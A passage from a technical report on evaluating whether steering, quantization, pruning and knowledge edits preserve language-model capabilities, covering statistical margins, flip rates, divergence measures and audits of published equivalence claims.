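Each model also needs its own verdict. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* shows how much an edit's effects can vary between models. It reports on steering the Llama model mentioned earlier and a Qwen model with 27 billion weights toward honesty. The Llama model lost 16 points on MMLU under one method.

One of their methods changes an activation only if it falls on the dishonest side of a boundary, and then moves it to a fixed target on the honest side. In principle, this should leave ordinary text alone. It preserved the Qwen model's capabilities but degraded the Llama model's. The researchers found that Llama's activations for ordinary questions lay close to the boundary or on the wrong side. The method therefore treated many harmless questions as dishonest answers and changed their activations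 by a large amount.

Another of their methods moves each activation in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so it hardly changes those just on the wrong side. This method preserved capabilities better. Averaging the two models' results would have hidden both the failure and the clue to its cause.

A general check of writing quality didn't catch the edited model's decline on the benchmarks either. The researchers chose each setting to make the model as honest as possible while keeping at least 90% of its usual coherence, as scored by another model. On Llama, the fixed-target method met this requirement, scoring 87 for coherence compared with 95 for the unsteered model under an honest prompt.

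### When an average is useful

The best argument for averaging is that it gives more precise results. Suppose an edit lowers the score by 1.5 points on each of four suites, and each suite has 825 items and a discordance of 12%. With a 3-point margin, every suite would be *undetermined*, and none of the four falls would be statistically significant. Pooling the items halves the standard error and gives an interval from a loss of 0.5 points to a loss of 2.5. The developer would then know that the edit does some harm and that the average loss is within 3 points, which they could not conclude from the separate verdicts.

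Averages also make it easier to compare methods. Yang and colleagues measured 11 side effects for each of 23 methods, many of them tested at 14 strengths. That gives thousands of separate verdicts, too many to compare one by one. A composite score is a reasonable way to find the few methods worth testing properly.

Each suite's score is itself an average, so an unchanged score across MMLU's 57 subjects could hide a large loss in law and a gain in history. But requiring a separate pass for each subject would be impractical. The subjects average about 246 questions, which at a discordance of 14% is enough only for a margin of about 6 points. A harmless edit with an 80% chance of passing each subject would also almost never pass all 57.

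How finely the tester divides the suites should depend on what people will use the model for. MMLU can be one suite if the model will answer questions on many subjects, but a model that will be used in a law firm needs a separate law suite with enough items for a verdict. The tester should make these divisions before the test, because anyone who looks through MMLU's 57 subjects afterwards will find some that, by chance, seem to have improved or got worse.

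The developer can accept all of these arguments and still report the separate results, with an average beside them and an explanation of how it was calculated. Readers can then use the average to compare methods and the separate verdicts to determine whether the model has kept its capabilities.

### The table to print

A report should give readers enough information to check each verdict and apply a stricter margin if they have one. The table below does this for the invented example. The intervals combine the two one-sided 95% bounds, the margin is 3 points for every suite, and "threshold" means the competence threshold.

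| Suite | Items | Chance / threshold | Unedited → edited | Lost / gained | Change in points (interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1,500 | 25% / 55% | 68.0% → 67.2% | 66 / 54 | −0.8 (−2.0 to +0.4) | Preserved |
| Maths | 1,300 | 0% / 30% | 74.0% → 66.0% | 156 / 52 | −8.0 (−9.8 to −6.2) | Degraded |
| Code | 60 | 0% / 30% | 55.0% → 55.0% | 3 / 3 | 0.0 (−6.7 to +6.7) | Undetermined |
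| Expert questions | 450 | 25% / 55% | 26.4% → 26.9% | 70 / 72 | +0.4 (−3.9 to +4.8) | Uninformative |
| *Plain average, for comparison only* | | | | | −2.1 (−4.2 to 0.0) | None |
| **All four suites** | | | | | | **Claim refuted by maths** |

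## Why stable outputs do not show preserved capability

An edited model that answers almost exactly as it did before has not necessarily kept its capabilities, because the answers it repeats may be wrong. It can also change many of its answers without getting worse. The tester therefore has to measure correctness separately from output stability, meaning how closely the answers match those given before the edit.

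Suppose four developers each edit a model and test it on 2,000 four-option questions, with a 3-point margin and a competence threshold of 55%. (All the numbers in this table are invented.)

| Combination | Answers that changed | Score before → after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and competent | 1% | 75% → 75% | Preserved |
| Stable and incompetent | 1% | 26% → 26% | Uninformative |
| Changed but equally competent | 20% | 75% → 75% | Preserved |
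| Changed and worse | 20% | 75% → 63% | Degraded |

A flip rate of 1% is compatible with both *preserved* and *uninformative*, and a flip rate of 20% with both *preserved* and *degraded*.

All of these combinations occur in practice. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compressed several chat models with six quantization methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. One 8-bit method left the scores and nearly all the individual answers unchanged, which is the stable and competent case. Cloe was stable but incompetent on CoLA, where it and the original model apparently gave every sentence the same label.

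Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compressed a Gemma model with 4 billion weights using two pruning methods, which set some of the weights to zero. On GSM8K, the two compressed versions were equally far from the original by one common measure and changed nearly the same share of tokens. But one scored 4.8 points higher than the original, and the other scored 33.3 points lower. A tester who knew only how much the outputs had changed would have treated the two versions as equally good.

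### What the stability measures leave out

Testers use several measures of stability, and none of them replaces a test of correct answers.

| Measure | What it compares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The two models' answers to each item | Whether either answer is right |
| KL divergence | The probabilities the two models give to each possible next token | Which token is right, and what the model would go on to write |
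| Change in perplexity | How well each model predicts real text on average | Losses on some tokens that gains on others cancel |
| Fluency or coherence rating | How well the answers read, usually in another model's judgement | Whether the facts and the reasoning are right |

KL divergence needs more explanation. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the unedited model's probability for a token and q is the edited model's, the divergence at that position is

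KL = Σ p × ln(p ÷ q)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly, and testers usually average it over many positions.

Suppose the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Lyon" 40%, and the edited model reverses them. The KL divergence is 0.08 and the most likely word has changed. If the probabilities move from 90% and 10% to 70% and 30%, the divergence is higher (0.12), but the most likely word is still "Paris". In both cases, the divergence and the most likely word would be the same whether the correct answer was "Paris" or "Lyon".

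Perplexity does depend on the right word, because it measures how much probability a model gives to the words of a real text, but it is an average. A model that gives two words a probability of 0.4 each has a perplexity of 2.5. An edited model that gives them 0.2 and 0.8 has the same perplexity, even though it is half as likely to produce the first word. Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual tokens in Wikipedia text before and after quantization. The changes looked like random noise, with about as many increases as decreases, which leaves perplexity almost unchanged however much the generated text degrades. They recommend reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

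Papers also differ in what they count as a "flip". Dutta and colleagues count an item only if its answer changes between right and wrong, which this report calls discordance. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their figures by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU. Felicio counts individual tokens, so one long answer can contain many flips.

### What a low flip rate can establish

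A sufficiently low flip rate does limit the loss on the items tested. If both models give the same answer to an item, they get the same mark for it, so only the items with different answers can move the score:

size of the score change ≤ discordance ≤ flip rate

When Khan and Tiwari rounded their model's weights to 8 bits, the flip rate was 1.5%, so accuracy on those items can't have fallen by more than 1.5 points. If the items were a random sample of a larger set, the loss on that set would be below about 2 points with 95% confidence. At 4 bits, the same reasoning shows only that the loss is at most 11 points, which isn't enough to establish that it is within a 3-point margin.

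This method doesn't need an answer key, so a developer can use it on real user requests, as long as the answers are short enough to compare automatically. If the flip rate is too high to rule out a meaningful drop in score, the tester has to mark only the changed answers, because unchanged answers can't affect the difference between the scores. With 2,000 questions and a flip rate of 8%, that means marking the answers to 160 questions. The tester still has to mark a sample of the unedited model's answers to check that it was competent before the edit.

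The limit is too loose for many compressed models. The median discordance in Singh's collection was 12%, and the flip rate is at least as high as the discordance.

### Where the inference stops

When the unedited model got an item wrong, a matching answer from the edited model is the same mistake. If the unedited model scored 30% and no answer changed, 70% of the matching answers are wrong. A weak model can also lose a large share of its capability while few of its answers change, because it had little capability to lose. A small drop in points can hide a large loss for the same reason.

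The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones tested. In Khan and Tiwari's study, compression changed a far larger share of the answers to unfamiliar questions. An edit could barely change a model's continuations of encyclopedia articles and still disrupt its tool calls, and testing on more encyclopedia text would not reveal the disruption.

Long answers are the hardest case, because small risks accumulate. As an invented example, suppose an edit gives every token a 0.1% chance of derailing the answer, perhaps by starting a loop that the model can't escape. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, this would spoil about one answer. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, the chance of at least one derailment is

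1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or 86%. The multiple-choice test would show almost perfect stability, while most long answers would fail.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that the model never recovers. Real models often recover, and many changed tokens are harmless synonyms. Felicio also found that changed tokens tend to cluster, so more answers stay unchanged than the formula implies. The 86% figure therefore doesn't predict the effect of any real edit, and you can't calculate the true figure from a flip rate on short answers or a per-token average. Felicio measured every change by having both models read the same text and predict each next token, and notes that this doesn't show how changes compound when a model continues from its own words.

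Dutta and colleagues found that, with two compression methods, 12% to 30% of answers changed between right and wrong on GSM8K, where answers are longer, compared with 2% to 4% on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They attribute the difference to GSM8K being harder. Answer length may also contribute, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of difficulty.

### The same score from different answers

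A model's score can stay the same while its answers change. Dutta and colleagues call changes between right and wrong answers "flips". Across their six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. When they removed layers from a Llama model, its MMLU score hardly changed at first, while the number of changed answers rose steadily.

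Dutta and colleagues use the model's confidence to explain why an edit repairs about as many answers as it breaks, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers. On MMLU, a Llama model with 70 billion weights gave its chosen option a probability that was on average 0.76 higher than the runner-up's when it was right, but only 0.43 higher when it was wrong. Compression shifts the probabilities slightly, so it tends to change the uncertain answers, which were more often wrong to begin with. A 4-bit version of this model changed 5.0% of the original's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

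Suppose the original model had been right on 60% of the questions. About 3.0% of all its answers would go from right to wrong, and another 5.3% would be wrong answers that changed. If a third of those changed to the right option by chance, the model would gain back 1.8 points. These gains would partly cancel the losses, so the score would fall by only 1.2 points although 8.3% of the answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers that change usually become right more than a third of the time, since the remaining options aren't equally likely.

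Across 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a task in Singh's survey, the median change in score was 2.2 points, and the median discordance was 5.4 times as large. (The median of the ratios for individual pairings was 3.85, but that excludes every pairing with no change in score.) The ratio was about 5.2 for both the older and the newer compressed models.

That factor of about five depends on the number of test items, so a tester can't use it to convert discordance into lost points. If an edit causes no true loss and the discordance is 12%, random variation alone produces a median score change of 2.3 points on 100 items and 0.7 points on 1,000. The discordance is then about 5 times the score change with 100 items and 16 times with 1,000.

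In 145 of the pairings, the compressed model's score was identical to the original's, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. The median discordance among the 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case was a compressed model with 7 billion weights, tested on one MMLU subject of 198 questions. Compression made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct, each 17.17% of the total. Singh notes that exact ties are more likely by chance on such a small suite and that this model came from the older, less stable group. With so few questions and so many changed answers, the verdict at a 3-point margin would be *undetermined* despite the identical scores.

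The changed answers don't refute a claim about capability, but they matter to people who rely on particular answers staying the same. Dutta and colleagues go further and treat flips as a warning of damage that multiple-choice scores miss. They tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten. All six compressed versions of the Llama model with 70 billion weights scored below the original's 7.43, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The researchers also read some of the answers. For example, when a prompt asked for only books published after 1980, a 4-bit version included books from 1954.

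This is reasonable evidence that benchmark scores can miss a decline in long answers, but it is weaker than it looks. One compressed version of a smaller Llama model scored 0.35 points above its original, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's marking. The same noise could have affected the larger model's scores. Since all six comparisons used the same baseline score, one lucky result for the original would have made every compressed version look worse. The researchers also describe their reading of the answers as subjective. A high discordance is therefore a good reason to test long answers, but it can't replace those tests.

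### How well divergence predicts damage

If the divergence between two models reliably predicted the loss of capability, a developer could do much less testing. Two recent studies help show how reliable that prediction is.

Felicio studied how well divergence predicts changed decisions, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. The most reliable predictor was total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. It is 0.2 in both of the Paris examples above, although the most likely word changed in only one of them. Averaged over many positions, the share of tokens that changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. In a later test on models outside the study, its median fell to 0.91 for one model on code.

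KL divergence was almost as good when Felicio compared compressed versions of one model on the same text. Among pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL divergence was lower for the version with more changed tokens in only 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, this error rate rose to 10.8%, compared with 1.3% for total variation. Much of the error comes from averaging. In worked arithmetic solutions, the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few tokens account for most of the divergence, so the same average KL means fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose.

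For a given model and kind of text, the number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so a compression method that cuts the divergence by three quarters only about halves the number of changed tokens.

This kind of information is useful for speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one keeps those that match its own choice. The more often the two models agree, the more time the method saves. In Felicio's tests on a widely used serving engine, total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens to within 1% to 3% on average. But predicting whether answers will be correct also requires knowing how changed tokens lead to wrong answers, which Felicio did not study. The two pruned Gemma models show how much that relationship can affect the result.

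Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, use KL divergence as a limit on steering. Their method multiplies the activation of each neuron in certain layers by its own factor. They estimate how much scaling a neuron would help the target behaviour (g) and how much it would disturb the model's output on continuations of Wikipedia text (F). Each neuron's adjustment is then proportional to

g ÷ (F + λ)

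where λ is a constant that prevents extreme changes to neurons with very small F. A neuron that helps a lot and disturbs little gets the largest adjustment. They scale all the adjustments together so that the estimated divergence equals a chosen budget, and then limit the most extreme ones in some of the experiments.

The table gives their results at the strongest steering they tested. "Unwanted behaviour" is the share of harmful requests that succeeded, continuations that were toxic or answers that were false, depending on the goal. "Capability" is the average score on three benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

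| Model and goal | Unwanted behaviour | Capability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, safety | 14.00% → 1.00% | 68.87 → 65.31 | −3.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, safety | 15.50% → 1.75% | 74.48 → 73.37 | −1.11 |
| Llama 2 7B, toxicity | 37.33% → 16.50% | 36.48 → 37.89 | +1.41 |
| Qwen3 4B, toxicity | 19.17% → 1.00% | 74.48 → 74.96 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false answers | 17.75% → 0.75% | 73.07 → 73.01 | −0.06 |
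| Qwen3 4B, false answers | 32.50% → 29.75% | 74.79 → 74.90 | +0.11 |

The budget probably helps preserve capability. A simpler version of the method chose neurons only by their effect on the target behaviour and scaled them all equally. On Llama 3, it made the model about as safe but lowered capability by 8.56 points, compared with 3.56 for the full method. The 3.56-point loss still exceeds a 3-point margin, and because it is an average, the loss on one benchmark could be even larger.

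A KL budget can't replace a margin in points, because the two are too loosely related. For safety edits to Qwen3, raising the budget about 80-fold lowered average capability by only 0.68 points. Wu and colleagues describe the divergence as a proxy rather than a guarantee. They tested it by doubling the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time in Llama 3, and found that larger divergences went with lower benchmark scores. This supports using divergence as a proxy, but the edits were cruder than the ones their method makes, and they tested only one model. KL divergence is a sensible way to choose which settings to test, provided the developer then runs the capability suites, as Wu and colleagues did.

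### Why coherent text is not enough

Coherence is an even weaker guide, since a fluent answer can be wrong. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured coherence and accuracy on the same answers. The study used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a plain request such as "be funny" and selects which of a model's internal features to adjust. Two Llama models explained their reasoning on 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of each explanation from 1 to 5. The results below are averages over 14 requested behaviours.

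| Model | Accuracy, unsteered → steered | Coherence, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 64.1% → 46.3% | 4.57 → 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | 85.5% → 73.4% | 4.95 → 3.89 |

(The study's headline fall from 66% to 46% for the smaller model compares steering with a prompt that asks for the behaviour, not with the unsteered model.)

Accuracy and coherence fell together, so a low coherence rating is a useful warning, but a high one is much less informative. The unsteered 8B model averaged 4.57 out of 5 for coherence and still got more than a third of the questions wrong. Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.30 for both models, so coherence accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Between 70% and 90% of the answers with a perfect coherence rating were correct.

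Sprejer and colleagues tested only one steering strength, the tool's default, and counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark its choice in the required format. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from failing to give answers in that format rather than from lost knowledge.

An answer does have to be readable before anyone can tell whether it is right. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward and away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs, at a range of strengths. They therefore drew no conclusions from any condition in which more than 20% of the answers were degenerate, meaning too broken to use. The strength at which this happened varied greatly between models. A Mistral model produced no usable results at a strength of 6 in either direction, while a Qwen model stayed under the threshold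 even at 30.

The rule catches many, but not all, cases in which steering seems to work only because the model has broken down. In a follow-up test on 60 questions, Sharma and colleagues steered a Llama model away from sycophancy at different layers. The model appeared less sycophantic at four of them, but only 3% to 15% of its answers were correct, so it was mostly answering badly instead of correcting the user. At two of those layers, just 13% and 5% of the answers were degenerate, well within the limit.

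A 20% threshold is also far too high for a preservation test, especially if the tester scores only the readable answers, as Sharma and colleagues did. Suppose the unedited model scores 75%. After the edit, 15% of the answers are degenerate and the model gets 75% of the others right. Accuracy on the readable answers is unchanged, but users get a correct answer only about 64% of the time, a fall of 11 points. The tester should count degenerate answers as wrong and report their share separately. With a baseline of 75% and a 3-point margin, the edited model would then fail if more than 4% of its answers were degenerate, even if the rest were as accurate as before.

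## Checking published claims against these requirements

Most published claims give only part of the information that a verdict needs, and the useful numbers are often in an appendix. A reader can look for them in this order:

1. The unedited model's score on each suite. Without it, nobody can calculate a loss.
2. The chance level. If the unedited model scores close to it, the suite is *uninformative* and the reader can skip the other steps.
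3. The number of items in each suite.
4. The margin, and whether the researchers set it before the test.
5. The change on each suite, separately for each model and each strength of edit.
6. Each model's result on every item, which gives the discordance and therefore the interval.

A claim can fail several of these checks and still be true. They test the published evidence, not the model.

### Steering: changes "typically below 5%"

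*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* concludes in an appendix that steering preserves general capability because accuracy changed by less than 5 points in most cases. The researchers steered six models toward and away from three of the study's nine behaviours, at the greatest strength they used. They scored each model on MMLU and TriviaQA, producing six steered scores for each of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

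The table's fourth column, which isn't from the paper, shows what share of the above-chance score a 5-point loss would remove, assuming that guessing scores 25% on MMLU and close to zero on TriviaQA.

| Model and suite | Unsteered | Steered, lowest to highest | Share removed by a 5-point loss | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, MMLU | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | 9% | Yes, with enough items |
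| Qwen 14B, MMLU | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | 9% | Yes, with enough items |
| Qwen 3B, MMLU | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | 12% | Yes, with enough items |
| Llama 7B, TriviaQA | 47.0% | 43.3–46.3% | 11% | Yes, with enough items |
| Gemma 7B, TriviaQA | 33.7% | 32.6–33.6% | 15% | Yes, with enough items |
| Llama 7B, MMLU | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | 14% | No |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | 24% | Unclear |
| Qwen 32B, TriviaQA | 64.2% | 64.2% | 8% | Unclear |
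| Qwen 14B, TriviaQA | 62.8% | 62.8% | 8% | Unclear |
| Qwen 3B, TriviaQA | 37.5% | 37.5% | 13% | Unclear |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | 18.0% | 18.0% | 28% | Unclear |
| Gemma 7B, MMLU | 22.0% | 22.0% | No headroom | Uninformative |

The largest change was below 5 points in 10 of the 12 pairs, so "typically" is accurate. But some of those 10 pairs provide little evidence about steering.

The Gemma model scored 22.0% on MMLU both with and without steering, which is below chance, so there was no measurable ability for steering to remove. A faulty scoring rule can produce a score this low, as the strict answer filter did for Singh's Qwen model on GSM8K.

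The 7-billion-weight Qwen model's scores are also suspicious, because they were lower than the 3-billion-weight Qwen model's on both suites. The larger model may often have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. This could also explain how steering raised its MMLU score by as much as 12.3 points, since a steering vector is more likely to change how a model writes its answers than to add knowledge of academic subjects.

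The four Qwen models' TriviaQA scores did not change in any of their 24 steered runs. If the suite had 1,000 questions and steering switched 2% of the answers between right and wrong, the gains and losses would cancel exactly only about 18% of the time, so 24 unchanged scores suggest that almost no answers switched. Steering may have had no effect on these questions, or it may have been inactive during the test. The same vectors changed the 7-billion-weight model's MMLU score considerably, and the paper describes the steering as acting on the prompt in one place and on the tokens after it in another. The researchers could settle the question by counting the answers whose wording changed.

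The Llama model's MMLU scores are evidence against the claim. All six steered scores were lower than the unsteered one, by 6.0 points on average and 8.5 at most.

The other five pairs support the claim if the test suites were large enough, but the table and its description don't include item counts. At a discordance of 12%, ruling out a 5-point loss in the worst steered run would take about 1,900 items for Llama on TriviaQA, about 1,000 for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model on MMLU, and fewer than 300 for each of the other three. The full MMLU test set is easily large enough.

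Steering may well have preserved the capabilities of most of these models, including those with unclear results. The evidence is reasonably good for the two largest Qwen models on MMLU, but it doesn't justify the general conclusion.

### Compression: an audit of 16 claims

Singh searched for claims of equivalence in papers introducing compression methods, official pages for compressed models, and documentation from software vendors. Singh found 17 claims but later excluded one because its recorded quotation had been put together from a table cell and wasn't in the source.

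None of the other 16 sources declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible". Six gave a number, but it was always a measured result rather than a limit on the acceptable loss. Singh checked this by searching the full text of every source, including footnotes and appendices. One vendor came close to discussing a margin when it noted that users might tolerate different losses of accuracy.

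None of the 16 sources published per-item results for the tasks in its claim. Three model pages from Red Hat AI included per-item results, but for other benchmarks. So readers couldn't calculate the discordance for any of the claims, however many items the developers had used.

Five of the claims couldn't be assessed numerically:

- The paper on LLM.int8(), an 8-bit compression method, and a Meta blog post about compressed Llama models presented their main evidence as charts, without item counts.
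- Two documents about the vLLM engine gave no baseline score.
- The paper on AWQ, a 4-bit method, made its claim about image captions. A caption gets a graded score, and Singh's method needs answers that are either right or wrong.

Singh checked whether each of the remaining 11 had enough items for a harmless edit to pass 80% of the time with a margin of 2 points. Only the paper on GPTQ, another 4-bit method, had too few, with 1,838 items when it needed 2,010. That result is uncertain because the paper doesn't report the discordance, which Singh estimated at 13.0% from 792 similar comparisons. The paper would have had enough items if its discordance were below about 11.9%, as it was in 345 of those comparisons.

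The other ten claims had at least 12,410 items each and needed at most 2,255, but these counts combine all the benchmarks in a claim. One 8-bit Llama model had 28,659 items in total and needed 2,081, so a benchmark the size of GSM8K, with 1,319 problems, would be too small for a separate verdict at the same discordance. Having enough items means that the test could give a useful answer, not that the model would pass.

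Singh's first analysis found that one claim out of 12 fell below the threshold. Singh then reinterpreted the audit's rules and treated the largest difference each source reported as that source's own margin, which raised the count to five. Excluding the AWQ claim lowered it to four. Singh published this less favourable result, but withdrew it after ten days and returned to the 2-point margin, for a final count of one out of 11.

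The withdrawn method mistook a measured difference for a margin. Developers who measure a difference of 0.15 points haven't promised that the true difference is smaller than that. Testing against a 0.15-point margin would require about 178 times as many items as testing against a 2-point margin. Readers can easily make the same mistake when a paper reports a very small change. They should instead choose a margin based on their own needs.

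In the audit, two separate language-model sessions extracted the details of each claim and Singh resolved their disagreements, but no second person checked the work. The search also missed claims that weren't written out in words. Six Red Hat AI pages contained the same kind of results table, but only three described the recovery in a sentence. Two just put the scores side by side, and one gave the comparison only in the table. The 16 claims aren't a representative sample of the field. Singh doesn't call any of them false, and several are probably correct.

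### Knowledge editing: from edit success to general ability

Early knowledge-editing studies mostly checked edit success, rephrasing and locality. Two later studies found losses of general ability that those checks miss. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested four editing methods on eight kinds of task, including reasoning, question answering and summarisation. They found that edits could succeed while performance on these tasks declined, especially after many successive edits. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) similarly found, using general benchmarks, that the methods it tested mostly preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions retained more of their abilities.

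More recent studies often include general benchmarks, but a reader still has to check what each score measures. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied how editing and unlearning affect related facts in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights. They arranged the facts in each subject into levels, from broad concepts to specific details, and changed facts at each level. Their questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

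One experiment used gradient ascent on four subjects, with between 1 and 10,000 training examples. All 60 reported accuracies are multiples of 1/24, such as 4.17%, 16.67% and 29.17%, so each score probably comes from 24 questions. The paper mentions 100 sets of evaluation questions, but a single test of 100 questions couldn't produce a score of 4.17%.

With 24 questions, a model that guesses will score between 8% and 42% about 97% of the time, and 56 of the 60 scores in the table are in that range. Luo and colleagues use the table to confirm that the effects of unlearning depend on whether the changed fact is broad or specific. That could be true, but the table is weak evidence for it because the scores for different levels never differ by more than four questions.

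These low scores don't show that the models lost general knowledge either. The questions seem to test whether a model has adopted the changed fact, so a model that confidently gives the old answer would score close to zero. A score below chance can mean that the update failed.

In a second table, accuracy on broad biology questions with an editing method called MEND was 38.9% after training on 1,000 examples and 20.3% after training on 10,000. The table omits the number of questions, which can greatly affect the uncertainty in the size of the fall. If exactly one of the two edited versions was right on 30% of the questions, the 90% interval for the fall would be roughly 1 to 36 points with 24 questions, but 16 to 21 points with 1,000 questions. The table also omits the unedited model's score.

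On questions containing contradictory information, accuracy was 36.7% after editing with one example and 31.7% after editing with 10,000. That 5-point drop is 43% of the original margin above chance.

The clearest evidence on whether capability was preserved comes from an instruction-following test scored by another language model. The average score fell from 63.0% to 48.6% after editing and from 62.9% to 49.1% after unlearning. Even if the test had only 100 items and a discordance of 30%, the loss from editing would be at least 5.7 points with 95% confidence, so the verdict would be *degraded* at a 3-point margin.

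Luo and colleagues also conclude that unlearning preserved this ability better than editing did. That may be true, but the two final scores differ by only half a point, which isn't enough to establish it. At a discordance of 12%, showing that a difference this small wasn't due to chance would take about 13,000 items.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the average score was 76.1% after editing and 76.0% after unlearning. The researchers describe performance as stable, and the scores did vary little with the number of training examples. But the unedited model's score isn't in the text, so readers can't tell from it whether both methods preserved the original score or lowered it by about the same amount.

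### What a reader can conclude when something is missing

If a paper leaves out the baseline, the reader can still calculate the largest possible loss on the tested items. No model can score above 100%, so an edited model that scores 96% has lost at most 4 points, and one that scores 76% has lost at most 24. A score well above chance also shows that the edited model kept at least part of the ability. Taking the baseline from another paper is risky because the prompt or scoring rule may differ.

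If the item count is missing, the reader may be able to work it out from the scores, as with the multiples of 1/24. For a standard suite, the reader can also assume the best case, that the researchers used the full test set. If the result still can't rule out a loss larger than the margin, the claim isn't supported. For example, at Singh's median discordance for GSM8K, a measured loss of 1 point on the full test set has an upper limit of about 2.3 points, so it can't rule out a loss larger than 2 points.

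The reader can sometimes manage without per-item results too. The two models can disagree on an item only if at least one of them gets it wrong, so the discordance can't exceed the sum of their error rates. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 82.7% on MMLU without steering and 81.1% in its worst steered run. The error rates are 17.3% and 18.9%, so the discordance is at most 36.2%. If the researchers used all 14,042 questions, the upper limit on the loss is

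1.6 + 1.645 × √(0.362 ÷ 14,042) × 100 ≈ 2.4 points

This limit holds at any discordance, and it would support a verdict of *preserved* on MMLU for someone who had set a 3-point margin beforehand. With only 100 questions, the same calculation gives a limit of about 11.5 points.

If a paper gives only an average across suites, the reader can use it to find damage but not to rule it out. When the average falls by 4 points, at least one suite must have fallen by 4 points or more.

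If the baseline, the item counts and the separate results are all missing, the reader learns little more than that the researchers reported no serious damage. The next step is to ask them for the per-item results. Singh points out that for a benchmark of a few thousand items, these take up only a few megabytes.
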